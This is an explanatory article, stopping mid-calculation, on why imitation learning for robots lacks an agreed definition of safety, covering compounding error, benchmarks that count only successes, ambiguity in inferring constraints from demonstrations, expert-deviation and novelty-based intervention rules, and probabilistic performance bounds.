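# What counts as a safe policy in imitation learning, and how the lack of an agreed definition affects evaluation

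## What is an imitation-learned policy, and how is it usually tested?

Imitation learning trains robots and other automatic systems from examples. A person demonstrates a task, usually by steering the robot through it, and a learning program uses the recordings to fit a policy, which is a rule that maps what the robot observes to its next action. Nobody has to program the behaviour by hand or write a reward function, a formula that scores actions as good or bad. According to *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (Zare, Kebria and colleagues, 2023), the method appeals because experts can often demonstrate what they cannot program. Engineers have applied it to robot arms, navigation and self-driving cars.

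Researchers judge these policies mostly by how often they finish the task. Some also want to know whether a policy is safe, but there are several definitions of safety and researchers don't agree on which is right. A robot arm that has to carry a full cup of water to a table can illustrate the disagreement.

### From demonstrations to a policy

An operator uses a hand controller to move the arm through the job perhaps fifty times. Each recording, or demonstration, pairs what the robot observed at each moment (camera images, joint positions, whether the gripper was open) with the command the operator gave. If the arm takes 20 commands a second and the carry lasts ten seconds, one demonstration contains 200 pairs and fifty demonstrations contain 10,000.

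Behaviour cloning, the simplest and most common form of imitation learning, treats these pairs as an ordinary prediction problem. Write oₜ for the observation at step t, aₜ for the operator's command, and π(aₜ | oₜ) for the probability that the policy π gives to that command. Training then minimises the loss

L(π) = − Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ),

summed over every pair in the data. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, state the same objective as a maximisation. The loss falls as the policy puts more probability on what the operator did. For a policy that outputs one command plus random noise of fixed width, it comes down to the squared distance between the policy's command and the operator's. Nothing in the formula refers to water. An error of two degrees at the wrist costs the same whether the cup is half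 empty or full to the brim.

After training, the policy runs by itself. It outputs a command, the arm moves, and the next observation depends on where that movement left the cup. One complete run, from the start state to success, failure or timeout, is called a rollout.

### Why a small error on the recordings can grow on the robot

All the observations in training come from states that the operator reached, but in a rollout they come from states that the policy reaches, which can become increasingly different. If the policy tips the cup a little further than the operator ever did, the next camera image shows a tilt that none of the fifty recordings contain. The data then do not determine the right response, and the next command is likely to be worse. Zare and colleagues call this covariate shift, and add that a cloned policy has not learned how to return to the demonstrated states.

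Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical bound on the damage. Let ε be the chance that the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. Let T be the number of steps, and let J be the total cost of a run in which each step costs between 0 and 1. With D for the demonstrator,

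J(π) ≤ J(D) + T²ε.

T is squared because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps, and in the worst case every later step, up to T of them, also goes wrong.

If the carry takes 200 steps and the policy departs from the operator once in a thousand steps, the bound allows up to 200² × 0.001 = 40 units of extra cost, or 40 bad steps. For a 400-step carry, it allows up to 160. If each mistake stayed isolated, the expected numbers of bad steps would be 0.2 and 0.4. A robot that never recovers from its first mistake would average about 19 bad steps in the shorter carry and 71 in the longer one. These averages are below the bound, but they still show close to a fourfold increase for a task twice as long.

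Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy, DAgger, in which the learned policy chooses some of the actions and the expert labels the states it reaches. The extra cost then grows roughly as uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For a tilted cup, u is small because a good operator rights it within a few steps. For spilt water, u is large if the cost counts every step with water on the floor, because the cost keeps growing after the expert takes over.

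*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that behaviour cloning can avoid the quadratic growth. The growth is only linear in T when training uses the logarithmic loss above, the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state, and the class of policies contains the demonstrator and shares its parameters across time steps. The dependence on T can disappear when a run earns a single reward for success, however long it takes.

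But *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) argues that such results require a policy to match the demonstrator more closely than is possible when actions are continuous quantities, as robot commands usually are. The paper constructs systems in which disturbances die out by themselves, and proves that a smooth, deterministic imitator's error in execution can still exceed its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. These systems are worst cases built for the proof. The paper also reports that sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the problem, and that more complex policies of the kind now in common use reduced it in simulations.

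### The policies in use in 2026

Lazzati and colleagues report that virtually all state-of-the-art robot policies predict a chunk of the next k commands, and the robot executes some or all of it before the policy uses a new observation. Researchers still dispute why chunking helps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that chunking limits compounding error if the physical system is stable. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) injected small action errors into twelve manipulation tasks and found few states that were confidently stable. Where the growth rate could be resolved, the errors commonly grew. Lazzati and colleagues found that on 90 simulated tasks a policy acting on a deliberately old observation did as well as a chunked one, and they attribute part of chunking's benefit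 elsewhere to an effect like averaging over several policies. In the cup example, an arm executing a chunk of ten commands at 20 a second does not react to sloshing for half a second.

A diffusion policy produces its chunk by starting from random noise and removing the noise in several passes, guided by the current observation, until a usable sequence of commands remains. The usual argument for it is that demonstrators differ. If half the recordings take the cup to the left of a vase and half to the right, a policy that outputs the average drives into the vase, whereas a diffusion policy can represent both routes. (Lazzati and colleagues remark that trained diffusion policies rarely show much of this variety in practice.)

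Flow matching also goes from noise to action, but along a path fixed in advance. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a version in which training mixes a demonstrated chunk A with noise n to get τA + (1 − τ)n, for τ between 0 and 1, and the network learns the velocity along that line. At run time the program starts from pure noise at τ = 0 and follows the learned velocity to τ = 1. Each step requires another evaluation of the network, which delays the robot's response. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) aims to reduce this delay by starting from recently executed actions.

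*AdaVLA* (2026) defines a vision-language-action model as a large policy that takes camera images, a written instruction and the robot's current state, and outputs an action chunk (a short sequence of actions). Developers start with a model already trained on images and text, then train it further on robot demonstrations. Early models divided each dimension of movement into bins and predicted the bin numbers as if they were words. According to *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026), more recent ones add a diffusion or flow-matching component that generates continuous commands. The standard reference design is π0, in which a smaller "action expert" network takes the vision-language model's features as input and generates the movement by flow matching. The training target is still the operator's actions, with an instruction such as "carry the cup to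 the table" as an additional input.

### How a test is run

A policy's behaviour can't be predicted from its training loss. Ahmed and Begum (2026) point out in *TAIL-Safe* that flow-matching and diffusion policies can fail even under conditions that their training covered, because small approximation errors accumulate. Testers therefore run the policy and count its successes and failures.

For the cup task, a tester chooses a set of start states (where the cup stands, how the arm is posed), a time limit, and a goal condition such as "the cup is on the table". The policy gets one rollout from each start state. A rollout scores 1 if it meets the goal condition before time runs out and 0 otherwise. The success rate is the average of these scores.

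Policies are often tested with a modest number of rollouts. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 per task in simulation and 20 on a real robot. If 21 of 30 rollouts succeed, the success rate is 70 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 52 to 83 per cent, so the figure for a single task is rough and an average over many tasks is more reliable. Success rates also depend on the starting conditions. On composite kitchen tasks seen in training, the paper's strongest model succeeded in 40.6 per cent of rollouts under normal conditions, 28.8 per cent with the cameras slightly moved, and 27.9 per cent with noise added to the arm's starting joint angles.

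Two simulated test suites recur in work on policy safety. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built one of them, *LIBERO*, to study how a robot learns one task after another, and it has since become a standard test for vision-language-action models. It has 130 tasks for a robot arm, with 50 human demonstrations each. Three groups of ten tasks vary the spatial arrangement, the objects and the goal respectively. The other hundred tasks mix all three, and ten of those are long. The original protocol allows 20 rollouts per task, each with at most 600 steps. Liu and colleagues used the success rate both to choose which saved version of a policy to keep and to grade the policies.

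A LIBERO goal is a list of statements about the scene that must all be true at once, such as Open(X), On(A, B) or In(A, B). For the task "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", the goal file requires that the drawer is open and that the bowl is in it. The simulation stops as soon as both are true. The same file places a plate on the table, but the goal does not mention it, so a robot that knocked the plate to the floor on the way to the drawer would still score a full success.

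Scores on LIBERO are now high. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eighteen policies on LIBERO's standard suites, and fifteen averaged above 90 per cent, but it also found that successful rollouts can be unsafe.

RoboCasa365 is larger and much harder. It has 365 household tasks, of which 65 need a single skill, such as closing a fridge, and 300 need several in sequence. The robot is an arm on a wheeled base, and the benchmark includes 2,500 simulated kitchens for training and ten more for evaluation. After training on human demonstrations of 300 tasks, the best of four policies averaged a 20 per cent success rate. With extra simulated data and further training on the tested tasks, the same type of policy reached 51.1 per cent in the evaluation kitchens.

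Each RoboCasa365 task has one yes-or-no success condition, which can be met at any point before the time limit. The task descriptions mostly specify where objects should end up, such as a mug under the coffee dispenser with the machine switched on, or a knife from the drawer on the cutting board. They don't cover how the robot carries the knife. A few tasks, such as rinsing every part of a sink, presumably require checking what happened along the way, but only to determine whether the robot completed the task.

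This kind of test therefore records only whether each rollout met the goal condition in time. If the arm spills half of the cup's contents and then sets the cup on the table, the rollout still counts as a success. The score also leaves out how hard the arm hit anything and what it knocked over. When the simulation stops at success, as in LIBERO, the test can't show whether the cup was so close to the edge that it would have fallen a second later.

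Scoring every failure as 0 also discards information about what went wrong. Nasiriany and colleagues reviewed the failed rollouts of their weakest tasks. In one task, the robot sometimes tried to turn on the wrong stove burner. In another, which involved packing lunches, it sometimes did not move to the containers.

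## Why has imitation learning no agreed definition of safety?

To score the cup rollouts for safety, a tester needs a list of what counts as unsafe, and the operator's recordings don't contain one. In *To Do or Not to Do*, Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026) claim that the field also has "no general consensus on what makes an IL [imitation learning] policy safe", and they give three reasons.

The first reason is that end users choose the tasks. An engineer who builds a welding station knows the task and can write down its limits before training starts. The developer of a household arm doesn't know whether its owner will teach it to carry water, load a dishwasher or hand over scissors, and so has no limits to build into the training.

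The second reason is that what counts as safe depends on context. Ahmed and colleagues describe a robot carrying a jar of liquid, where a spill is a serious threat in an older adult's home but may matter much less in a factory. The robots in both places could have learned from the same recordings. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar example from driving, where the safe gap between merging cars is smaller in slow, dense traffic and larger in bad weather.

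The third reason is the lack of a reliable dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and the robot's command. Most safety methods in control theory need such a model, but a few noisy demonstrations are rarely enough to build one. For the cup, the model would have to predict how the water sloshes at each tilt and acceleration.

The third difficulty, the lack of a model, is different because people can still agree on what is unsafe. A household can agree that spilling is unsafe without a model of how liquid sloshes. But without a model, a definition is hard to check or enforce, and definitions that refer to the future, such as "the arm can still stop in time", are hard to use.

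According to Ahmed and colleagues, the few existing papers on safe imitation learning work around these problems by using information that demonstrations don't normally contain. Some researchers wrote the constraints by hand or defined safety for one task only. Others built a simulator of the task or let the robot experiment in a restricted environment. So definitions exist, but most were made for a particular task.

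### Ten demonstrations and a vase

A careful operator presumably obeyed the missing rules, but the same demonstrations can fit several different rules. Suppose a vase stands between the shelf and the table, and in all ten recordings the operator carries the cup past it on the left, never closer than 12 cm. At least five rules fit these recordings. The accompanying table shows how each one applies to two paths that the operator never took.

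| Possible rule | Pass 30 cm to the right | Pass 5 cm to the left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is forbidden; the operator just prefers the left | allowed | allowed |
| Do not touch the vase | allowed | allowed |
| Keep the cup at least 10 cm from the vase | allowed | forbidden |
| Keep off the right-hand side, where a laptop stands | forbidden | allowed |
| Go only where the recordings went | forbidden | forbidden |

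Ten more recordings on the left would not distinguish between these rules. A single safe recording on the right would eliminate the laptop rule but not the first three. Asking the operator may help, though Papadopoulos and Vouros note in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) that experts often can't state the constraints they follow.

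Behaviour cloning never requires a choice between the rules, because its loss falls when the policy goes left, whatever the operator's reason for going left. But if the policy drifts to the right, a tester has to choose between them to decide whether that rollout was unsafe.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) counts the possible unsafe sets in a grid of 25 cells. Each cell may be safe or unsafe, so there are 2²⁵ (about 33.5 million) possible sets. A safe demonstration establishes only that the cells it crosses are safe. After one demonstration 262,144 sets remained, and after four there were still 256 (2⁸), because the four demonstrations left eight cells uncrossed and any combination of those might be unsafe.

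Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to infer from demonstrations the constraints that the demonstrator respected. In their survey, Liu and colleagues call this problem ill-posed because different constraints can explain the same demonstrations equally well. They illustrate this with a single demonstrated path that three different forbidden regions could each explain.

### What it takes to narrow the choice

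Chou and colleagues reduced the 256 sets to three by assuming that the demonstrator was minimising a known cost function, in this case the length of the path. Any shorter path to the goal must then cross something forbidden, or the demonstrator would have taken it. Under this assumption, the ten trips on the left of the vase are evidence of a rule against something on the right only if the right-hand side is the shorter way round. In the grid, three sets remained because at least one of two cells had to be unsafe, but no shorter path crossed only one of them.

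Chou and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited demonstrations, this method can establish that a state is unsafe only if it lies within Δx of the surface of the unsafe region, where Δx is the farthest the robot can move in one step. Any path that goes deeper also crosses this outer layer, which could by itself explain why the demonstrator avoided the path. For an arm that moves at most 2 cm per step, the method could identify at most the outer 2 cm of the vase as unsafe.

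People also don't minimise a cost exactly. In a driving-simulator experiment, Chou and colleagues treated a path as certainly unsafe if its cost was less than 90 per cent of the human path's cost. Between 90 and 100 per cent, they reduced the probability that the path was unsafe linearly from one to zero. Their method still recovered the obstacle approximately, but with a larger error than in their other experiments.

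A bigger problem is that the cost has to be known beforehand. If the operator's aims are unknown too, a preference for the left and a ban on the right explain the recordings equally well. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, methods in this field usually avoid the ambiguity by assuming that the reward is observable. Inferring the reward is also ambiguous. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, work with the set of all rewards compatible with several imperfect demonstrators. They prove that the set can only shrink as data are added, but some ambiguity generally remains.

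*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) relaxes other assumptions by requiring neither a known dynamics model nor recordings of unsafe behaviour. The method learns a local model from the safe demonstrations, uses it to generate nearby paths with a higher reward, and treats those paths as examples of what the constraint forbids. The main setting still assumes a known reward and demonstrations that are at least locally optimal, although an appendix treats unknown rewards. Assuming a known reward is awkward for imitation learning, since much of its appeal is that nobody has to write one.

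Using several demonstrators can help distinguish a habit from a rule. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sorts demonstrations into groups with different preferences, and treats a state as forbidden only if doing so makes the demonstrations in every group more likely. If one group of operators regularly passes the vase on the right, the method rejects the laptop rule. It could still wrongly infer a rule from a habit that all the operators share.

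When several constraints fit the demonstrations, the designer must choose among them, and the obvious ways of choosing have opposite faults. One common choice is the smallest constraint that explains the demonstrations. This reproduces behaviour well, but it tends to permit too much. If the operator had no reason to go near the laptop, the smallest constraint doesn't protect the laptop.

Treating everything undemonstrated as unsafe has the opposite effect. Papadopoulos and Vouros discuss a method that estimates the probability that each step belongs to the demonstrated behaviour, then multiplies these probabilities over the whole run. They warn that this makes a robot very conservative. If each of 200 steps gets 0.99, the product is only about 0.13, so the method would classify an almost entirely familiar run as probably unsafe.

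Treating undemonstrated behaviour as unsafe can also be wrong. In an experiment in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023), a program learned to drive straight ahead from demonstrations that always turned left or right. Plain imitation failed at this, although driving straight was safe. Yet demonstrations of passing a vase on either side have much the same pattern, and in that case taking the undemonstrated middle path would hit the vase.

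*Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) takes a more cautious approach. It counts a state as guaranteed safe only if every constraint consistent with the demonstrations allows it, and as guaranteed unsafe only if every such constraint forbids it. It leaves other states undecided. Under the five rules above, neither new path would be guaranteed safe or unsafe. Nothing would be guaranteed unsafe, because one of the rules forbids nothing.

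Even if the reward is known, another ambiguity remains, because safe demonstrations can't show which set of states the demonstrator meant to avoid. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) compares a demonstrator who avoids the failure set (for instance, all states in which the arm is touching the vase) with one who avoids the backward reachable tube, the larger set of all states from which that failure has become inevitable. Anyone who avoids touching the vase must also avoid the states that lead inevitably to touching it, so the two demonstrators have exactly the same best policies.

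The difference matters when the robot changes. Suppose an arm is heading straight for the vase and can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. At 1 metre per second it needs 10 cm to stop, and at half that speed it needs 2.5 cm. The vase is the same size in both cases, but the faster arm must avoid a region that extends further in front of the vase. Qadri and colleagues conclude that a constraint learned on one system can't simply be carried over to another with different dynamics.

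### Form and content

People who disagree about safety may disagree about the form of its definition, its content, or both. The form determines whether safety means staying out of a set of states, keeping an expected cost within a budget, or keeping the probability of an accident below some figure. The content specifies which outcomes are bad and how bad they are. "The chance of a spill must stay below one in a thousand" and "the chance of touching the vase must stay below one in a thousand" have the same form but different content. "Never spill" and "spill less than 5 millilitres per run on average" both concern spills but differ in form.

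Control theory and safe reinforcement learning have well-developed formal ways to define safety, but both leave the designer to decide what counts as unsafe. A control theorist takes a failure set as given and computes the states from which the robot can still avoid it. Safe reinforcement learning usually uses a constrained Markov decision process, which sets a limit on expected cumulative cost. The designer still has to decide whether spilt water belongs in the failure set, or what cost to assign it. Bharadhwaj (2021), in *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment*, observed that most earlier work on safe reinforcement learning for control used simple checks for failure, such as whether the robot had fallen over.

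Some researchers have borrowed these forms for imitation learning. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) adds a safety layer to a policy trained on real driving data. The method decides which actions are safe by checking whether the car would still have a safe fallback manoeuvre in the worst case. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a more recent benchmark for robot arms, scores each written constraint separately, and task success independently of safety. It provides one form for many tasks, but people still have to write the constraints.

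Of the three reasons Ahmed and colleagues give, unknown tasks and changing contexts prevent a designer from specifying which outcomes are unsafe, and the missing dynamics model limits which forms of definition are practical. A designer can infer the unsafe outcomes from demonstrations only by making assumptions about what the demonstrator wanted, as the vase example shows. Ahmed and colleagues therefore propose a definition that doesn't need a list of bad outcomes. Their execution guarantee holds when a policy reliably attains its best achievable success rate from a given region.

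Bharadhwaj had already offered a general definition of safe robot behaviour, as guarantees that prevent catastrophic failures affecting the robot or the people and objects around it. The definition applies to imitation learning as much as to reinforcement learning, so it is a partial counterexample to the claim that no universal definition exists. But it leaves open which failures count as catastrophic. Bharadhwaj proposes that human auditors watch segments of the robot's behaviour and mark each one as acceptable or not. Auditors could therefore disagree about the same behaviour, such as a spill, even if the definition itself may be universal.

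### Is the problem special to imitation learning?

Much of the difficulty in defining safety is not specific to imitation learning. The survey of reinforcement learning by Liu and colleagues starts from the observation that constraints in real tasks are often unknown, hard to write down and dependent on context. Bharadhwaj gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for placing a cup of water on a table. The reward does not stop it from spilling water on nearby electronics, and the safest behaviour might be to move the electronics first. It is hard to see which simple constraint would produce that behaviour, however the robot was trained.

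Still, imitation learning makes the lack of a definition easier to overlook. In reinforcement learning, someone must write a reward and can include a penalty for spills, for example. Behaviour cloning learns only from recordings, so there is no reward to add a penalty to. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) says that safety is hard for these systems because they learn from a teacher's perspective and receive no direct signal about safety. It suggests that they may need to learn to tell safe examples and teachers from unsafe ones.

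The recordings also show mostly successes, so they may contain no example of a failure such as spilt water. Ahmed and Begum point out that knowledge of how a task can fail has to come either from people or from failed demonstrations, which may be unavailable because collecting them is dangerous. In reinforcement learning, a robot can at least fail in a simulator and incur a cost, if somebody has defined one.

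Ahmed and colleagues make the original claim in the introduction to a paper that goes on to offer a definition, so they have some interest in there being a gap, and they don't systematically count the definitions in use. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *LIBERO-Safety*. They call existing safety approaches for vision-language-action models fragmented, and criticize inconsistent test protocols and the lack of a unified evaluation framework. This is narrower than a complaint about definitions because it concerns measurement, but it comes from a different group working on a different kind of policy.

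Some researchers may not want a single definition. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a survey of robots that push, grip or otherwise touch things, recommends reporting a small set of interpretable measures instead of a single reward or cost. The lack of a universal definition would then be less of a problem, but researchers would still have to agree on which measures to include.

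Bharadhwaj's definition of safety is general, and control theory has forms of definition that imitation learning can use, so the claim that there is "no universal definition" is probably too strong if taken literally. The claim does look right about which outcomes count as unsafe, because none of this work supplies a shared list of bad outcomes that would apply to whatever an end user decides to teach.

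### The habit of counting only successes

Ahmed and colleagues also blame the field's reliance on success rates. This reliance has probably helped keep the definition unsettled, because a researcher who reports only a success rate never has to decide whether a spill counts as unsafe.

The standard benchmarks have not required researchers to settle on a definition either. Cui and colleagues compared ten earlier manipulation benchmarks and found that eight, including the original LIBERO, did not cover physical safety. *SafeMimic* (2025) similarly argues that earlier work in which robots learned by themselves in the real world dealt with how to reset the scene without human help but generally avoided the issue of safety.

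The focus on success is presumably both a cause and an effect of the lack of an agreed definition of safety. Without a shared definition, success is the easiest thing to compare across papers, and even Ahmed and colleagues use success rate as the primary measure in their experiments.

Benchmarks have begun to score safety, but SafeVLA-Bench, LIBERO-Safety and *MANIGUARD*, which all appeared in 2026, use different constraints and don't all start counting violations at the same point. LIBERO-Safety applies its constraints at every step, while *MANIGUARD* counts violations only from the arm's first contact with an object relevant to the task. If a vase isn't relevant to the task, an arm that knocks it over while reaching for a cup could violate a rule to leave the vase standing under LIBERO-Safety's timing but not under *MANIGUARD*'s.

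## Is a policy safe if it stays close to its demonstrator?

Evaluators can avoid listing bad outcomes by using the demonstrator as the standard for safety. If an operator carried a cup safely fifty times, a policy that does what the operator would have done is presumably safe too, and nobody has to decide whether a spill is worse than a broken vase. Some researchers measure closeness by comparing the policy's actions with the demonstrator's. Others compare how well the policy and the demonstrator achieve the demonstrator's unstated goals.

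### Comparing actions

The best-known action rule comes from Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They wanted DAgger to need fewer labels from the expert. Their method, SafeDAgger, adds a second network called the safety policy, which predicts whether the learned policy is about to differ from the expert. With π for the learned policy, π* for the expert and o for the camera image, a state counts as unsafe if

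‖π(o) − π*(o)‖² > τ,

where τ is a threshold fixed in advance. Training the safety policy requires the expert's actions, but afterwards it makes its prediction without asking the expert.

In their driving experiment, Zhang and Cho compared only steering angles, on a scale from −1 to 1, and ignored the brake. They set the threshold τ to 0.0025, so a steering difference above 0.05 counted as unsafe. They chose this value so that about 20 per cent of the initial training examples would count as unsafe, and did not base it on how far a car can drift before it hits something.

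Training starts with recordings of the expert driving. The program trains the learned policy to imitate them and the safety policy to predict where the learned policy's actions will differ greatly from the expert's. Then the learned policy drives, and the expert takes over whenever the safety policy predicts a large difference. The program adds only the states that triggered this prediction to the data, along with the expert's actions, then retrains both networks and repeats the cycle.

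Zhang and Cho tested the method in a racing simulator, with a rule-based program as the expert. A policy trained only on the initial recordings drove perfectly on three new tracks as long as the expert could take over, which happened 7.1 per cent of the time on empty roads and 10.8 per cent in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the policy drove perfectly without the expert, and it had improved much faster than one trained by ordinary DAgger on the same number of examples. Zhang and Cho used deviation from the expert as a warning sign, but they judged the driving, and whether the warning worked, by counting completed laps and measuring collision damage.

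The rule is a flawed definition of safety because it measures the size of a difference but not its consequences. Suppose an arm reaches past a glass and the threshold corresponds to 1 cm. Under the rule, a policy that passes 3 cm further from the glass than the operator did is unsafe, while one that passes 5 mm closer and knocks the glass over is safe. A threshold strict enough to catch the second policy would also flag many harmless movements.

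### Novelty and risk

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) made much the same objection in *ThriftyDAgger*. A large difference from the expert may not matter while a gripper moves through free space, but it does when the gripper is closing on an object. They also argued that unfamiliarity isn't enough on its own. A robot may have seen many examples of moving a fork towards a person's mouth, but there is still little room for error.

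Their method therefore asks for human help on two grounds. The first is novelty. The program trains several copies of the policy on random resamples of the demonstrations and measures how much their outputs vary in a given state. The copies tend to agree where there are plenty of data and to disagree elsewhere. The other ground is risk, defined as

risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a),

where Q is a learned estimate of the chance that the policy will reach the goal after taking action a in state s, discounted so that a later success counts for less. A person takes over if either novelty or risk is above its threshold. The robot gets control back when its proposed action is close to the person's and its risk has fallen below a stricter threshold, so the action difference is still part of the method.

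The supervisor states a budget, such as asking for help in 1 per cent of time steps, and the program sets the two thresholds for calling a person at the 99th percentile of the novelty and risk values seen so far. The stricter risk threshold for handing control back is the median risk. This makes good use of a person's time, but it defines "risky" relative to the other states this robot has visited, so the program would still class the riskiest 1 per cent of states as risky even if the robot never endangered anything.

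Hoque and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated task in which an arm threads a ring over a cylinder. Without help, the policy trained by ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 73 of 100 rollouts, against 24 each for SafeDAgger and behaviour cloning. Removing either novelty or risk from ThriftyDAgger reduced its successes to 49. ThriftyDAgger interrupted the supervisor less often during training (0.9 times per successful run, against 3.9 for SafeDAgger) but needed more than twice as many human actions, because each intervention lasted longer. In a study with ten participants who each supervised three simulated robots, ThriftyDAgger averaged 9.2 completed tasks, compared with 3.0 for SafeDAgger.

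These figures all measure task success or human effort. The risk estimate measures only whether the robot will finish the task, so a robot that reliably threads the ring while scraping someone's hand would receive a low risk estimate.

More recent methods have mostly moved further from comparing actions. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) found in simulated driving that uncertainty estimates did not match when a human supervisor would intervene, and that a fixed threshold adapts poorly as the policy learns. Its method instead imitates the supervisor's decisions about when to intervene. It still uses the demonstrator as the standard for acting, and now also for judging danger.

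*Reward-DAgger* (2026) calls the expert when a general-purpose model of task progress indicates trouble. Diff-DAgger, one of the methods it is compared with, uses a diffusion policy's own denoising loss as a measure of uncertainty. The survey *Physical AI* points out that methods that ask for help use a threshold to control how often they ask, so they work only as well as the estimates the threshold relies on.

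### Alarms without an expert

Other researchers use the same idea when no expert is available, with a monitor that raises an alarm if the robot's run stops looking normal. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026), for instance, scores how abnormal each recent window of observations and actions is, and reports a failure when the score exceeds a threshold calibrated on successful rollouts.

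*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) sets its threshold by conformal prediction, which uses past scores to limit the rate of false alarms. The guarantee depends on the test runs resembling the calibration runs, which is doubtful for a new task. However, the scores on successful runs looked similar for familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Calibrating on successes also gives no guarantee about how many failures the monitor misses. If "successful" only means that the robot reached the goal, the examples of normal behaviour may include a run in which it knocked a plate to the floor.

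Many departures from normal are harmless. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that observations unlike the training data don't always lead to failure. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) therefore first measures how far an observation departs from the demonstrations, then uses a vision-language model to discard the harmless departures. This seems a clear improvement, but the second stage needs some idea of what counts as harm, and the main attraction of using the demonstrator as the standard was that it avoided that need.

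Ahmed and Begum keep distance from the demonstrations as part of a broader score. In TAIL-Safe, one component falls as the camera image becomes less like the expert's images. Training also penalises any score Q(s, a) above

1 − α‖a − a*‖,

where a* is the action from a successful run and α sets how quickly the limit falls. The limit falls equally in every direction, whether the arm moves towards the glass or away from it. Ahmed and Begum argue that small gripper movements produce only small changes in the quantities they track, such as how visible an object is and how well the gripper is placed to grasp it. That is reasonable for those quantities, but whether the arm touches a glass can change within a millimetre.

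They also observe that measures of uncertainty, such as disagreement between copies of a policy, can detect risky states but don't provide a way to recover from them.

### Comparing performance

If a difference from the demonstrator matters only for its consequences, it may be better to compare results. Niekum's *Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics* proposes the formula "Safety = Correctness + Confidence". Correctness means meeting or exceeding some measure of performance, and confidence means a guarantee of correctness, possibly a probabilistic one. Safe imitation then requires a high-confidence lower bound on the robot's performance relative to the human demonstrator's, obtained without knowing the true reward. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019) uses "safety" in a similarly broad sense, covering any method that bounds a performance metric with high confidence,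 and acknowledges that the word has many meanings in the literature.

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how to calculate such a bound. Let V(π, R) be the average total reward that policy π earns if the demonstrator's reward function is R, and let V*(R) be the most that any policy could earn. The robot's loss is

loss(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R).

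This loss measures how far the robot falls short of the best possible policy for the demonstrator's goals. The demonstrator can't do better than that policy, so an upper limit on the loss also limits how far the robot falls short of the demonstrator.

R is unknown, so the method has to infer it. Brown and Niekum start by treating all reward functions of a fixed overall size as equally plausible. (Without a fixed size, multiplying every reward by ten would multiply the loss by ten without changing the best behaviour.) They then assume that the demonstrator chooses action a in state s with a probability proportional to

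exp(c · Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is now the value of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. The number c represents the demonstrator's competence. At c = 0 the demonstrator acts at random, and as c rises, mistakes become rarer. Bayes' rule then makes a reward function more plausible the better it predicts the recordings.

For example, suppose an operator can carry the cup past the vase at a distance of 12 cm or 5 cm, and only two rewards are possible. Under the first, closeness matters, so the wide path is worth 1 and the close path 0.4. Under the second, closeness is harmless and both paths are worth 1. With c = 5, the operator takes the wide path 95 per cent of the time under the first reward and half the time under the second. The robot always takes the close path, so its loss is 0.6 if closeness matters and 0 if it doesn't.

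The two rewards start with equal probability. If the first recording shows the wide path, the probability that closeness matters rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.5), or about 66 per cent. If the second shows the close path, it falls to 15 per cent, and a third recording that also shows the close path lowers it to 1.7 per cent.

Real tasks have far too many possible rewards to list, so Brown and Niekum use a random-sampling method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws rewards roughly in proportion to their plausibility. They calculate the robot's loss under each draw, sort the losses from smallest to largest, and look near the top of the list. The value at risk at level α is the loss that the robot stays within under a share α of the plausible rewards. Because a finite sample gives only an estimate of this value, they go slightly further up the list, to position

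k = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉,

where N is the number of draws and z is 1.645 for 95 per cent confidence. With 1,000 draws and α = 0.95, k is ⌈950 + 11.3 − 0.5⌉ = 961.

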